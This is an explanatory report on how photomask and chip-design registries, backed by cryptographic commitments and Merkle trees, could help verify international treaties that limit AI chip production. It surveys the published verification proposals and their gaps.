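# Photomask and Chip Design Registries for Verifying AI Treaties

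## How a chip design becomes a set of photomasks

A photomask, also called a mask or reticle, is a quartz or glass plate that carries the pattern of one layer of a computer chip. A chip factory uses light to project the pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and repeats the step with other masks for the other layers until the wafer holds finished chips. A mask set is all the masks for one chip product.

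Governments that agreed to limit AI chips would need to check what each factory was making, and one option is a registry of photomasks and chip designs. Factories under the treaty would register their mask sets and designers would register their finished designs, so that inspectors could trace any chip made in a declared factory back to a declared design. How much inspectors could prove with such a registry depends on the steps that turn an engineer's circuit into a pattern on silicon.

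One example is Nvidia's H100, an accelerator (a chip for the large parallel calculations of AI) announced in 2022. It has 80 billion transistors. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC, a foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia says the H100 is made with TSMC's 4N process.

### From circuit description to tape-out

Nvidia's engineers start from performance requirements and describe the circuit's logic in code. They design some blocks of the circuit themselves and license others from vendors. *How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie) puts the design time for a leading AI chip at a year or longer, much of it spent simulating the circuit and checking the code for errors. Software then turns the code into a netlist, a list of the circuit elements and the connections between them. The netlist determines what the chip computes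 but not where each element goes on the chip.

The layout is a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, and it sets the position of each component. This is the first stage that involves the foundry, which supplies a process design kit containing the rules and component data for one of its manufacturing processes. Nvidia's layout has to follow TSMC's rules, and Nvidia could not take it to another foundry without redoing much of the physical design. A finished layout is therefore specific to one process, and usually to one foundry.

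Engineers store layouts in one of two file formats, GDSII or OASIS. GDSII dates from 1978, and OASIS was first specified in 2004, after chip layouts had begun to grow too large for GDSII. The release of a finished layout for mask making is called "tape-out", a term that Semiconductor Digest's *Is it time to switch to OASIS.MASK?* traces to the magnetic tapes for which GDSII was created.

Until tape-out, the designer holds all the design files. At tape-out, the designer sends a copy of the layout to the foundry but normally keeps the code and the netlist. This is a good time to register a design because the layout is complete, no mask exists yet, and two companies hold the same file. However, the foundry has only shapes, so it can confirm that a layout is the one it received but may have little idea what the circuit does.

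### From tape-out to a finished mask

The shapes on a mask differ from the shapes in the layout. Features on a leading chip are close to or smaller than the wavelength of the light that prints them, so a plain copy of the layout would print as a blur. Corners blur the most, and a square on the mask prints as a rounded square or even a circle. The foundry therefore computes a distorted pattern that will print as the intended one. Optical proximity correction does this by adjusting the shapes in the layout, while inverse lithography works backwards from the desired image on the wafer and often produces curved shapes. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang et al., 2026) calls such calculations the largest computing workload in chipmaking, since a modern chip has trillions of shapes to correct. Nvidia has said that its software cut the time needed for a single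 mask from up to half a month on ordinary processors to eight hours, according to Electronic Design's *GPU Software Brings New Level of Speed to Fab Chip Design* (2023).

The foundry usually does this work. An abstract from SPIE, the optics society, describes chip factories running these jobs every day on incoming designs. TSMC runs Nvidia's software within its own mask-making operations, according to *Nvidia's generative AI tool delivers a radical 60X performance boost for chipmakers* (Tom's Hardware, 2024). Foundries keep their correction recipes as trade secrets, so a company like Nvidia may never hold the final mask data for its own chip.

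Software then fractures the corrected polygons into rectangles and trapezoids that a mask-writing machine can draw, and adds control files for exposure dose, alignment and stepping. *From GDSII to Wafer* (2026) describes this stage for quantum chips, which go through the same flow. After all this processing, the mask data files differ so much from the layout file that a byte-by-byte comparison would be useless, but their geometry can still be compared. Siemens' *Mask data preparation* advertises software that checks the final data against the original GDSII or OASIS drawing.

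The mask shop uses the finished file to make the physical mask. TSMC runs its own mask shops, while many other factories buy masks from independent firms such as the American company Photronics. Photronics' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for the year to October 2025, describes the usual steps. An electron beam or a laser draws the pattern on a blank plate. The shop develops and etches the exposed areas, inspects the plate for defects, checks it against the customer's data, repairs what it can and cleans the plate. It then fits a pellicle (a thin membrane that keeps dust out of focus) if the mask needs one, inspects the mask again and ships it.

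Photronics sometimes has to deliver the first several masks of a set within 24 hours of receiving the design data, and it ships much of its work between one day and three weeks after the order. If a registry collected entries quarterly, factories would already be printing with many masks by the time those masks were registered, so registration would have to come before shipment.

### Printing the wafer

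At the factory, a machine called a scanner projects the mask's pattern onto the wafer one patch, or exposure field, at a time. On the NXE:3400B, a scanner from the Dutch manufacturer ASML, the field measures at most 26 by 33 mm, and ASML's later *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* has the same limit. The optics shrink the pattern fourfold in each direction, which also shrinks any errors the mask maker made. A full field takes up 104 by 132 mm on the mask, which fits on the industry's standard 6-inch plate, and a line 20 nanometres wide on the wafer is 80 nanometres wide on the mask.

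The scanner prints one field, moves the wafer and prints the next. One field can hold several copies of a small die (a single unpackaged chip), such as six dies of 10 by 10 mm. A large accelerator may need the whole field. Nvidia's Rubin has two compute dies, each as big as the field allows, according to SemiAnalysis' *Jensen Math Changes Every Year*.

Mask sets and products do not match one to one. A factory can place several customers' designs side by side in one exposure field, so that one mask set serves many products. A product can also need several mask sets. The package sold as an H100, for example, holds the main processor and six stacks of memory on an interposer, a chip that links them. The memory and the interposer are made with their own masks, separate from the processor's.

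The newest scanners, known as High NA, have a higher numerical aperture, meaning that their optics collect light over a wider range of angles and resolve finer detail. ASML's High NA machines, the *TWINSCAN EXE* series, keep the 6-inch mask but print only half the usual field, because their optics shrink the pattern more in one direction than in the other. A die the size of Rubin's would not fit, so designers must either arrange the chip within the smaller field or have the factory stitch two exposures together. A stitched layer can need two masks instead of one. Intel already uses High NA in volume production for selected layers of some laptop processors, and TSMC intends to follow from 2030. ASML and TSMC are also developing 12-inch masks that would remove the need for stitching, with a pilot line due by 2031 and readiness for production by 2033 (ASML 2026). A registry that started today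 would have to handle both 6-inch and 12-inch masks within a decade.

### Transmissive and reflective masks

Most masks work like a photographic slide. Deep-ultraviolet light, typically with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, passes through the clear parts of a quartz plate, and an opaque film blocks the rest.

Masks for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, are mirrors because most materials absorb this light too strongly to transmit it. Air also absorbs it strongly, so EUV scanners operate in a vacuum, as *Hole-Patterned Pellicles* explains. *Impact of Phase Defects on the Aerial Image* describes the usual mask as 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each pair 6.95 nanometres thick, with a patterned absorber on top. Light reflects off the mirror except where the absorber covers it. A pit or bump beneath the mirror layers can spoil the printed image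 even when the absorber is perfect.

Leading chips use both kinds, with EUV for the finest layers and deep ultraviolet for the others. The EUV share is growing. TrendForce cites a report that gives Samsung 20 EUV layers in its 3-nanometre process and a figure in the high twenties at 2 nanometres, with more than 30 planned at 1.4. (These process names are marketing labels and no longer measure any part of the chip.)

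### Why one layer may need several masks

Light of a given wavelength cannot separate two features that are too close together, so chipmakers split the layer's features between two or more masks. *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias* (2019) treats the split as a graph colouring problem. Each feature is a point, and a line joins any two features that are too close to print together. Each colour stands for a mask, and points joined by a line must have different colours. If three features are all too close to one another, they need three colours, so the layer needs at least three masks.

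Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that foundries came to rely on double, triple and even quadruple patterning from about the 22-nanometre generation. EUV light resolves finer detail, which reduces the need for multiple patterning but does not remove it. SemiAnalysis' *EUV Requirements Halved* reports one EUV multi-patterning step in TSMC's 5-nanometre process and several at 3 nanometres.

When a layer is split across several masks, no single mask shows the whole layer, so an inspector needs all of them to compare the layer with its declared drawing. A high mask count is also poor evidence that a chip is advanced. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips using only deep-ultraviolet light, and needs more masks for them than a factory with EUV scanners would.

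### Mask counts and costs

Nvidia's H100 takes 89 masks, according to a company figure reported by Electronic Design, which is the best published count for a leading design. Some chips take more than 100, according to Tom's Hardware. Figures for older processes are harder to find. *Photomask in shortage from China and AI chip development*, a 2023 trade post by Nenni, gives about 30 masks for a legacy process and 70 to 80 for the most advanced. The upper figure looks low, since the H100 was already in production by then. The figure of 30 is plausible, but that post is the only source for it.

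The registry's workload would be large. Ten mask makers reported 558,834 masks for the year to June 2020, according to an industry survey abstract published by SPIE. At 30 to 89 masks a set, that equals about 6,000 to 19,000 complete sets, although an unknown share of the masks must have been replacements or partial revisions.

Mask prices are mostly private, and the public figures are estimates. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) allows $2–3 million for a mask set at 28 nanometres, a mature process. That agrees with 2016 figures from AMD's technology chief, which Baas reproduces in his university lecture slides: $2 million at 28 nanometres, $4 million at 14 or 16, and $8–10 million at 7. For 3 nanometres, few public sources are better than *Chip Manufacturing Costs in 2025-2030*, a post on PatentPC's marketing blog, which puts a set at $30–50 million. Mask sets clearly cost more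 for newer processes. Photronics told investors in late 2025 that these processes need more masks per chip and bring higher prices per set.

Such sums would probably not deter a government that wanted a secret chip. At $40 million a set, masks add $4,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of 10,000 accelerators, and about $27 in a run of 1.5 million. Accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The expense would discourage small clandestine experiments more than it would discourage production at a scale that matters to a treaty.

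### From masks to products

The case for a registry is a more careful version of a motto at the mask maker Tekscend, "No masks - no chips!" In ordinary volume production, a factory can print only the patterns on its masks. A different chip needs a different pattern on at least one layer, and so at least one different mask. If a declared factory is making a product that isn't in the registry, then either it is using an unregistered mask or some entry in the registry is false. Inspectors could find a mask without an entry in the first case, and a mask or design that does not match its description in the second. This argument does not apply to factories that draw patterns directly on the wafer with a beam, or to undeclared factories.

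A mask can also show only what kind of chip a factory makes, not how many. It holds no record of how many times it has been used, so a factory could double its output of a declared accelerator without making a new mask. According to Grunewald and Phenicie, Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, all from one design. ASML's throughput target for the NXE:3400B is at least 125 wafers an hour at 96 exposures each, or 12,000 exposures an hour. At that rate, a single mask could print its layer for 1.5 million field-sized dies in 125 hours. Some exposures fall partly off the wafer's edge and some dies have defects, but even if half were lost, printing that layer for 1.5 million usable dies would take just over ten days.

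A mask also doesn't show where the chips went. The masks stay at the factory, but the wafers usually leave for another plant, where workers cut them into dies, test the dies and package the good ones.

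## What treaty proposals ask of chip factories and what a mask registry would add

Since 2023, researchers have proposed ways to check whether countries are keeping to an international agreement on AI. Several would send inspectors into chip factories to count chips, search for hidden machines or test samples. None of the proposals appears to set out a complete mask registry, so the case for a registry depends on what the other measures would miss.

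### What inspectors would do at a factory

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the longest list of factory measures. Baker imagines a treaty that requires states to report every advanced AI chip and the machines that make such chips, and considers how a state could cheat. A state might under-report a declared factory's output, so inspectors would put instruments on the machines, examine the factory's purchases and watch its gates continuously. It might hide extra machines there, so inspectors would search the site. It might also build a secret factory, which other states would have to find through satellite images, suppliers' sales records and inspections of suspicious sites. Baker adapts most of these methods from nuclear arms control to show that such verification could work, but does not recommend the system as policy.

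One of the measures, "design information verification", is a nuclear inspectors' term for checking a building against its declared layout, not a check on chip designs. Baker would use it to find secret rooms. The closest Baker comes to masks is a footnote on inspecting chip-making machines to verify that they build the required features into chips. Baker warns that this might be much harder and more disruptive than inspecting finished chips, and raise greater concerns about secrecy.

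In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want factory inspections to establish how many chips a site makes and what kind. Inspectors can partly infer the kind from the machines, since a site with EUV scanners can make the most advanced chips. Floor area and the number of lithography machines limit how many chips the site can make. Inspectors could also take sample chips, perhaps halfway through production, and check them for any safeguards the treaty requires.

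Counting EUV scanners would set only a very loose ceiling on AI chip production. A scanner that meets ASML's target of 125 wafers an hour could print 20 EUV layers on about 150 wafers a day, or 55,000 a year. Roughly 60 field-sized dies fit on a wafer, so one scanner could print the EUV layers for up to 3.3 million dies a year, before defects, which is more than the number of H100s Nvidia is thought to have shipped in 2024. The same scanner could instead spend the year on phone processors, and an inspector who only counted machines could not tell which chips it had made.

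Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose two measures. The first is factory inspections, which would use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to confirm a site's declared capacity and look for unauthorized production. They rate the feasibility of these inspections as high and think they would take less than a year to set up. The second measure applies if a treaty requires safeguards inside the chips. International inspectors would evaluate the chip design, then confirm that a few randomly selected finished chips match it. This is a step towards a registry, because inspectors would have a declared design to compare with the finished chips.

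In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) suggest that inspectors could hold factories to a maximum number of chips or to "only manufacturing authorized chip designs". They do not explain how an inspector would find out which design a factory was printing. They grade technological readiness as high for shutting factories down, medium for inspecting them, and low for verifying that new chips contain the required safeguards. Scher co-wrote both papers, so the lower grade for inspections may reflect a different scale more than a change of mind.

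The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has written a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under Article VI, an international technical body would coordinate monitoring of AI chips from fabrication until they are installed in a declared data centre. Any factory where the body could not track production would have to stop making AI chips. A council, at first just the United States and China, could also cap annual production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement. The article extends monitoring to "key inputs" and leaves the methods to an annex. Masks could qualify, although the example in MIRI's commentary is EUV machines.

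*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes the strictest control on designs. It concerns factories that make guarantee processors, security chips meant to enforce agreed rules on AI hardware. Manufacturing equipment could be set to produce only the standard design, and each machine would need an international representative's authorization to produce another. A scanner changes product when it receives different masks, so for scanners this restriction would amount to a list of permitted masks. This could suit a factory with one product. At a foundry that switches between many customers' chips all day, the representative would have to approve each new mask set once and let the machines check it from then on.

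The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The scenario describes a deal between the United States and China that lets each country verify where all the AI chips are without having to trust the other. AI chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would register with their government and submit to inspections, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending the plan on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The essay mentions no separate registration of chip designs or masks.

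### Which parts of a registry are already on paper

At least one patent outside the treaty literature covers recognising a genuine mask. *Secure fingerprinting of a trusted photomask*, by Karve, Muthinti and colleagues, describes a way to authenticate a mask that an outside manufacturer uses to make a customer's chip. The customer may worry that the manufacturer used the wrong mask by mistake, or that someone altered the right one. Treaty inspectors would face a harder problem, because the customer and the manufacturer could be working together to deceive them, in which case inspectors could place little trust in the customer's word that a mask is genuine.

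| Part of a registry | Nearest published source |
|---|---|
| Registration and inspection of factories | *AI 2040* |
| A rule that factories make only authorized designs | Barnett and colleagues |
| Comparison of sample chips with an evaluated design | Scher and Thiergart |
| Outside approval before a machine changes design | *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* |
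| Authentication of a physical mask | Karve and colleagues |
| An entry for every mask set, tied to a declared design | None known |
| Reports from mask shops before they ship a mask | None known |
| A record of each mask's use, repair and destruction | None known |

The last three rows describe the core of a registry and are inferred from how factories work. If a treaty allowed only authorized designs, inspectors would need a list of those designs and a way to link it to what the machines were printing. The masks are an obvious link. But no government or research group seems to have tested the idea, so any estimate of its cost or reliability is a guess.

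### Three rules a registry could serve

Inspectors would have to prove different things under different treaties. The proposals contain at least three rules for AI chips: factories could make none, no more than a set number, or only those with approved safeguards.

A ban on making AI chips demands the most from a registry because inspectors have to show that a factory makes none. Every mask in the factory must have an entry, every entry must match its mask, and no entry may describe an AI chip. A single unregistered mask set is enough to make this check fail. Inspectors would also need a reliable way to tell AI chips from other chips, which is a difficult problem.

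Governments could do without a mask registry if they closed the factories. Barnett and colleagues think that satellite images and electricity monitoring could verify a shutdown. But some production lines make both phone processors and AI chips, so closing them would be very expensive. MIRI's draft discusses a ban on new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring and anti-smuggling measures fail, and acknowledges that inspectors would still have to confirm that the remaining factories were making only non-AI chips. A mask registry would be most useful under that version of a ban.

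A mask registry would also burden companies that have nothing to do with AI. MIRI's draft leaves the sale of non-AI chips between member states unrestricted, but under a registry, every company that used a declared factory to make phone or car chips would have to file its designs. The Astral Codex Ten essay estimates that Plan A would move the AI chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance, and argues that this is tolerable. That estimate doesn't include the annoyance a mask registry would bring to much of the rest of the chip industry.

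**A production cap.** Here inspectors need a number, and the registry can supply only part of it. Suppose the cap is C, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of one H100). Let n be the number of working chips that factories make from a given design and w the capacity of each chip. The treaty then requires that

n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + … ≤ C

with one term for each design. A registry of designs could give inspectors each w. They would have to get each n from production counts, and they would need to know which design each wafer carried.

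A made-up example shows why the last step matters. A factory declares that it makes 10,000 wafers of phone processors and 1,000 wafers of accelerators a month, but it actually makes 9,500 and 1,500. The total is the same, so gate counts and silicon purchases look normal. If each wafer has 60 accelerator dies and half of them work, the factory gains 15,000 undeclared accelerators a month. MIRI's draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit. If the work scaled perfectly, 15,000 comparable chips would need about 19 hours.

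A simple list of masks would not expose this factory, because the extra wafers were printed with a registered mask set. Inspectors would have to know which masks had printed each wafer, or at least how often the factory had used the accelerator's masks. So under a cap, the registry has to include records of use that the factory cannot easily alter.

Under Plan A, governments might also cap production of consumer chips if it were heading for about twice its present level, while exempting chips redesigned so that they could not train AI. The redesigned and ordinary versions of a phone processor might look the same from outside, but an inspector who knew which masks the factory had used could tell them apart without opening the chips.

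A treaty could allow only AI chips that contain required safeguards, such as a mechanism that reports the chip's location. The registry would then have to prove that the masks carry exactly the approved layout. Recording the product name would not be enough, because a change to one mask could disconnect the safeguard and leave the rest of the chip working normally.

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) consider attacks on a chip from design through manufacturing and conclude that no existing countermeasure is sufficient alone. They recommend several overlapping checks, with the strongest assurance for the chips where an attack would do the most damage. They also call for neutral verification authorities and ways to share data without exposing trade secrets. For a registry, those ways could include cryptographic records.

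Tiers of this kind would make a registry much more affordable. Inspectors would face perhaps 6,000 to 19,000 mask sets a year, and they could compare every layer of an accelerator with its approved layout while giving a simple sensor chip a brief look. But a cheater would then have a strong reason to get an accelerator into the lowest tier, so some of the money saved on low-tier chips would have to fund surprise checks on whether they belonged there.

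Even a perfect match between masks and layout would not show that the safeguard works. The approved design could contain a mistake, and the masks would show only part of a safeguard that depends on software. Plan A, for instance, would eventually have chips carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt them. Relying on earlier estimates, MIRI expects that safeguards able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state will take another two to five years to develop. New chips with the safeguards might take around four more years to spread, though MIRI hopes that refitting existing chips would be quicker. A registry therefore could not support this rule for several years, unlike the other two.

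### Whether counting and custody would be enough

There is a good argument for leaving masks out altogether. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against the secret possession of AI chips, and none of them involves a mask. Each chip would have a unique identifier, states would report where it was, and inspectors would check a random sample. If M chips out of N break the rules, the number that inspectors must examine to have a probability p of finding at least one is about

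ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N).

Under Baker's formula for a single round of inspections, if 10,000 accelerators in a production run of 1.5 million lacked the required safeguard, inspectors would need to test about 345 chips to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 1,000 lacked it, they would need to test about 3,450. Either number looks manageable, at least if the test does not destroy the chip.

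Other checks could take place after chips leave the factory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to verify where controlled chips are, who has them and what they are used for. It focuses on methods that governments could introduce in about a year, and says these could also help monitor an international agreement. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, US rules from January 2026 on selling certain chips to China already require a third-party laboratory to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than reported.

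Memory sales provide another way to estimate the number of accelerators. The standard H100 uses five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory (the sixth position on the package holds no working memory), and two or three companies dominate the supply. If they sold 10 million stacks for accelerators of that type, there should be about two million accelerators. MIRI's proposal suggests monitoring memory production, main processor fabrication, and packaging and testing.

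A treaty would need most of this anyway, because a mask registry cannot show how many chips exist or where they went. The registry would be an extra expense and would probably be unpopular. Masks contain the physical layout of a company's product, so Baker's worry about the secrecy of chip-making machines applies at least as strongly to them. Taking masks out of service for inspection would also interrupt production. Baker assumes that inspectors can measure a factory's output without doing that, and warns that costs could otherwise be much higher.

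Counting and custody both depend on an honest label at the start. Custody begins when someone declares that a wafer holds AI chips, so no one tracks the wafer if the factory says it holds network processors. Sampling has the same weakness, because a sample of 345 chips is enough only if the 10,000 bad ones are in the pool inspectors draw from. If the factory never put them there, inspectors could test every chip in the pool and find nothing wrong.

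Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch a factory's gates and weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile. They could learn much less from the outside of a box of wafers. MIRI acknowledges that it is hard to judge a chip's function from its outward appearance, although elsewhere it calls AI chips easy to identify by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. These statements can both be true because the memory is added during packaging, usually after the wafer has left the factory, and the circuits are visible only in the layout or under a microscope. Counting high-bandwidth memory would also miss an accelerator designed to work without it.

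A registry would make a false label harder to maintain, because the factory would also need a false registry entry or a hidden mask set. It could also give earlier warning, because a factory must have its masks before it can finish any chips. Wasil and colleagues want verification to reveal a violation before the cheating country gains a meaningful advantage.

Neither approach covers a factory that inspectors do not know about. Baker writes that the International Atomic Energy Agency's older inspection system, which concentrated on declared nuclear sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart think that a country would find it very difficult to build a chip supply chain in secret, and that whistleblower programmes might be enough to expose one. If they are right, undeclared sites are less of a problem for chips than they were for uranium.

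If governments could run only one system, they should choose custody, because a treaty has little value if nobody knows where the chips are. A registry would be most useful at a foundry that makes accelerators and ordinary chips on the same machines, and much less necessary at a factory that makes one approved chip under constant observation. Governments could also limit the registry to advanced processes. MIRI's draft, for example, defines advanced chips as those made at 28 nanometres or better. That limit would spare many makers of simple chips, but it could miss a slower, less efficient accelerator made on an older process.

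## Deciding what the registry records and who may read it

An inspector examining a mask in a factory needs to know which chip it belongs to and whether anyone has lied about that chip. The designer and the foundry want to reveal as little as possible, since a competitor who obtained a layout file could study the chip months before it went on sale. Cryptography eases this conflict by letting a company commit to the contents of a file now and reveal them only when inspectors ask, but it doesn't stop the company from registering a false file.

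### What an entry contains

The fields below are a suggestion, roughly in the order in which companies produce the information.

| Field | What the company files | When | What inspectors see at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The company that owns the design | Tape-out | The name |
| Factory and process | The site and its manufacturing process | Tape-out | Both |
| Die size | Width and height | Tape-out | A commitment |
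| Layer list | Every layer and the masks it needs | Tape-out, updated when the foundry orders masks | A commitment |
| Layout | The finished drawing | Tape-out | A commitment |
| Mask data | The corrected pattern for each mask | Before shipment | One commitment per mask |
| Serial numbers and mask shop | The number on each plate and who made it | Before shipment | Both |
| Dates | Tape-out, shipment and first wafer | As they occur | The dates |
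| Status | On order, in use, in repair, retired or destroyed | At every change | The status |

A commitment is a short code that fixes a file's contents without revealing them.

Most of these fields are useful because they can be checked against someone else's records. Suppose an accelerator's layer list calls for 89 masks, but the mask shop's shipping records show 92. The factory would have to explain the extra three, which might be spares or might turn the chip into a different product. Similarly, if a mask turned up at a site other than the registered factory, the factory field would reveal the mismatch.

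At tape-out the designer and the foundry both hold the layout, so both should file a commitment to it. A mismatch would mean one of them had made a mistake or changed the file. Two companies cheating together would file commitments to the same false layout, so comparing the filings would not catch them. The entry must list each layer separately, because a revised chip often keeps some of the old masks.

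### Tape-out, mask delivery or first wafer

Tape-out is the earliest practical time to register a chip. Inspectors could classify the design before the factory was able to print it, and a designer whose chip they rejected would not yet have paid for masks. But the mask data and serial numbers don't exist at that point. Some designs never reach production, so a registry that stopped at tape-out would include chips that nobody made.

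By the time a mask is delivered, there is an object to inspect and, if the mask shop is independent, a second company that can confirm the shipment. TSMC has its own mask shops, so for those masks the registry would have to count a transfer within the company as a delivery. The masks in a set also arrive one at a time, so the registry entry would be completed gradually.

Requiring registration only when a factory prints the first wafer would limit the registry to chips that are actually made, but by then the factory already has the masks it needs. Any grace period would also give the factory an excuse, because an inspector who found an unregistered mask could not tell a violation from late paperwork.

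The registry could use all three dates. The designer and foundry would open the entry at tape-out, the mask shop would add each mask before shipping it, and the factory would update the entry's status when it reported the first wafer. Inspectors could then treat an unregistered mask found in a declared factory at any time as a violation.

### How a commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. A toy version reads the file as a list of numbers and keeps a running total that starts at zero. For each number, it multiplies the total by 7, adds the number and keeps the last two digits. A file containing 12 and then 35 gives 12 after the first step and 7 × 12 + 35 = 119 after the second, so its code is 19.

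Anyone could invent another file with the code 19. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce 256-bit codes. For an n-bit code, a brute-force search needs about 2ⁿ attempts to find a file that matches a given code, and about 2^(n/2) to find any two files that share a code. Finding two such files for SHA-256 would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

These figures come from *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018), which describes a system designed for North Korea. The North Korean government might commit to a complete list of its nuclear sites long before it would hand the list over, since others could use it to choose targets. Chip designers face a similar but milder problem.

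Reordering the shapes in a layout file can change its code without changing the chip the factory prints. Suppose the 12 and the 35 stand for two rectangles, and another program saves the same drawing with them in the opposite order. The code is now 7 × 35 + 12 = 257, or 57. Software can also make other harmless changes to real layout files, such as starting a polygon from a different corner, cutting it in two, updating a time stamp or converting the file from GDSII to OASIS. An honest company could therefore fail the check, and a dishonest one could blame its failure on the conversion.

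The registry therefore needs a canonical form, a set of rules that gives every pattern exactly one file. The rules might fix the unit of length, merge touching shapes within a layer, list each polygon's corners clockwise from the lowest left one, sort the polygons by position and delete time stamps. This would take a lot of computing and storage for a large chip, because layout files save space by storing a repeated block once and listing where it goes, and a canonical form may have to write out every copy. Companies could commit to both the file exactly as they sent it, which takes little computing, and the canonical form, which inspectors would need when two companies hold different files for the same pattern.

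A hash hides a file only if nobody can guess its contents, so hashing does not protect a short value such as die size. A die must fit within a 26 by 33 mm exposure field, so if the hashed size is given to the nearest 0.1 mm, there are at most 260 × 330 = 85,800 possible sizes. A laptop could hash them all in about a second and see which one matches the registered hash.

To prevent this, the company adds a salt, a long random number that an outsider would also have to guess, to the value before hashing it. When inspectors ask for the die size, the company reveals the size and the salt, and the inspectors recompute the code. Every field needs a different salt, because otherwise revealing the salt for one field would make the others easy to guess. A layout is too long to guess, but it also needs a salt, because otherwise someone with a stolen copy could confirm that it was the production version.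 The designer and foundry would have to share that salt for their codes to match.

Hash functions can also become insecure over time. Researchers have produced two different PDF documents with the same code under SHA-1, an older standard, years after cryptographers began to expect this. Companies should keep their original files so they can make new commitments when a function weakens.

Governments may distrust each other's hash functions too. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines American and Russian hash functions to track warheads, so that the result stays secure if either function does. A registry shared by the United States and China could combine SHA-256 with the Chinese standard SM3. Writing the two hashes side by side would prevent a company from swapping files, but a flaw in either function could still leak information, so the combination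 needs more careful design.

### Opening one layer at a time

A single commitment to a whole mask set would force the company to reveal everything or nothing. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing codes together in pairs until one code, the root, is left. Take four layers whose salted commitments are 19, 42, 60 and 08, and apply the toy function:

- 19 and 42 give 7 × 19 + 42 = 175, or 75.
- 60 and 08 give 7 × 60 + 8 = 428, or 28.
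- 75 and 28 give 7 × 75 + 28 = 553, or 53, which is the root.

The company registers only the root, 53. To open the third layer, it gives inspectors that layer's file and salt, along with the codes 08 and 75. The inspectors compute 60 from the file and salt, then use the two codes to compute 28 and then 53. This matches the root, so they know the company registered this file, and they have seen none of the other layers. If the company had substituted a file with the code 61, the inspectors would have ended with 60 instead of 53 and detected the mismatch.

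The proof stays short as the tree grows. It needs at most seven extra codes for a set of 89 masks, and would need 20 for a tree holding a year's output of about 560,000 masks.

Philippe and colleagues added a feature that would work well for chips. They laid a grid of 151,200 points over a map of North Korea and gave each point a place in the tree, whether or not it held a site. North Korea could then reveal one location without revealing the others, or prove whether its declaration included a place the United States asked about.

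A layout could have a similar grid, with one place for each square millimetre, or 858 per layer for a full exposure field. Inspectors could ask for the squares containing a required safeguard, or for a few at random. A second tree could order masks by serial number, so that an inspector holding a mask would receive either its entry or proof that it had none.

The same method can establish when an entry was made, which prevents a company from backdating it. If the registry publishes a new root every evening, any entry in that tree must have existed by then. Inspectors can also issue a random number every morning for companies to include in that day's commitments. A company could not have made the commitment before it received the number, so the two steps together show that the entry was made that day.

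The registry needs to record changes in a mask's status as a chain of linked entries. Perry and Zhukov propose a "Warhead Passport" in which each movement, inspection or dismantlement adds a commitment linked to the one before, so that nobody can rewrite an early step without invalidating the later ones. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, would confirm that each change followed the treaty's rules. A factory could use one to prove, without revealing which product any mask belonged to, that no mask had gone from "destroyed" back to "in use". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies showed the US State Department a prototype of the warhead system in 2023.

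### Unaltered records can still be false

The blogger nacicankaya suggests a similar scheme for finished chips in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. Factories commonly burn an identifier into each die during wafer testing. It typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position. An inspector can read it through the circuit board's test pins without opening the package. TSMC would put its identifiers into a Merkle tree and publish only the new root after each batch. Outsiders would not learn how many chips it had made, but an employee who later deleted some smuggled chips from the database could not make the altered list match the published root. The post does not confirm that TSMC has kept a complete archive, although it would be surprising if it had not.

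Much of this would work for masks. Foundries presumably keep mask records already, publishing a root costs almost nothing, and a record made before a dispute is harder to dismiss as fabricated. Chip identifiers could also help inspectors use the mask registry, since the lot number on a die could lead them to the factory's record of the masks it used for that lot.

A mask's serial number identifies only the plate. Someone could put the right number on the wrong pattern, so the registry also needs a cryptographic commitment to the mask data, and inspectors need a way to compare the plate with that data. Masks are also harder to inspect than chips, because they mostly stay inside the factory, where inspectors need its cooperation, while an inspector could read a chip's identifier in any data centre.

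In a footnote, nacicankaya dismisses the possibility that TSMC's original record was false as contrived, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments really wanted them. That reasoning holds for chips from past years but not for a treaty registry, whose members would know the rules when they wrote every entry. A cheater would register a false layout from the start. The hashes, salts and trees would still work as designed, but they would only show that the file had not been altered since it was registered.

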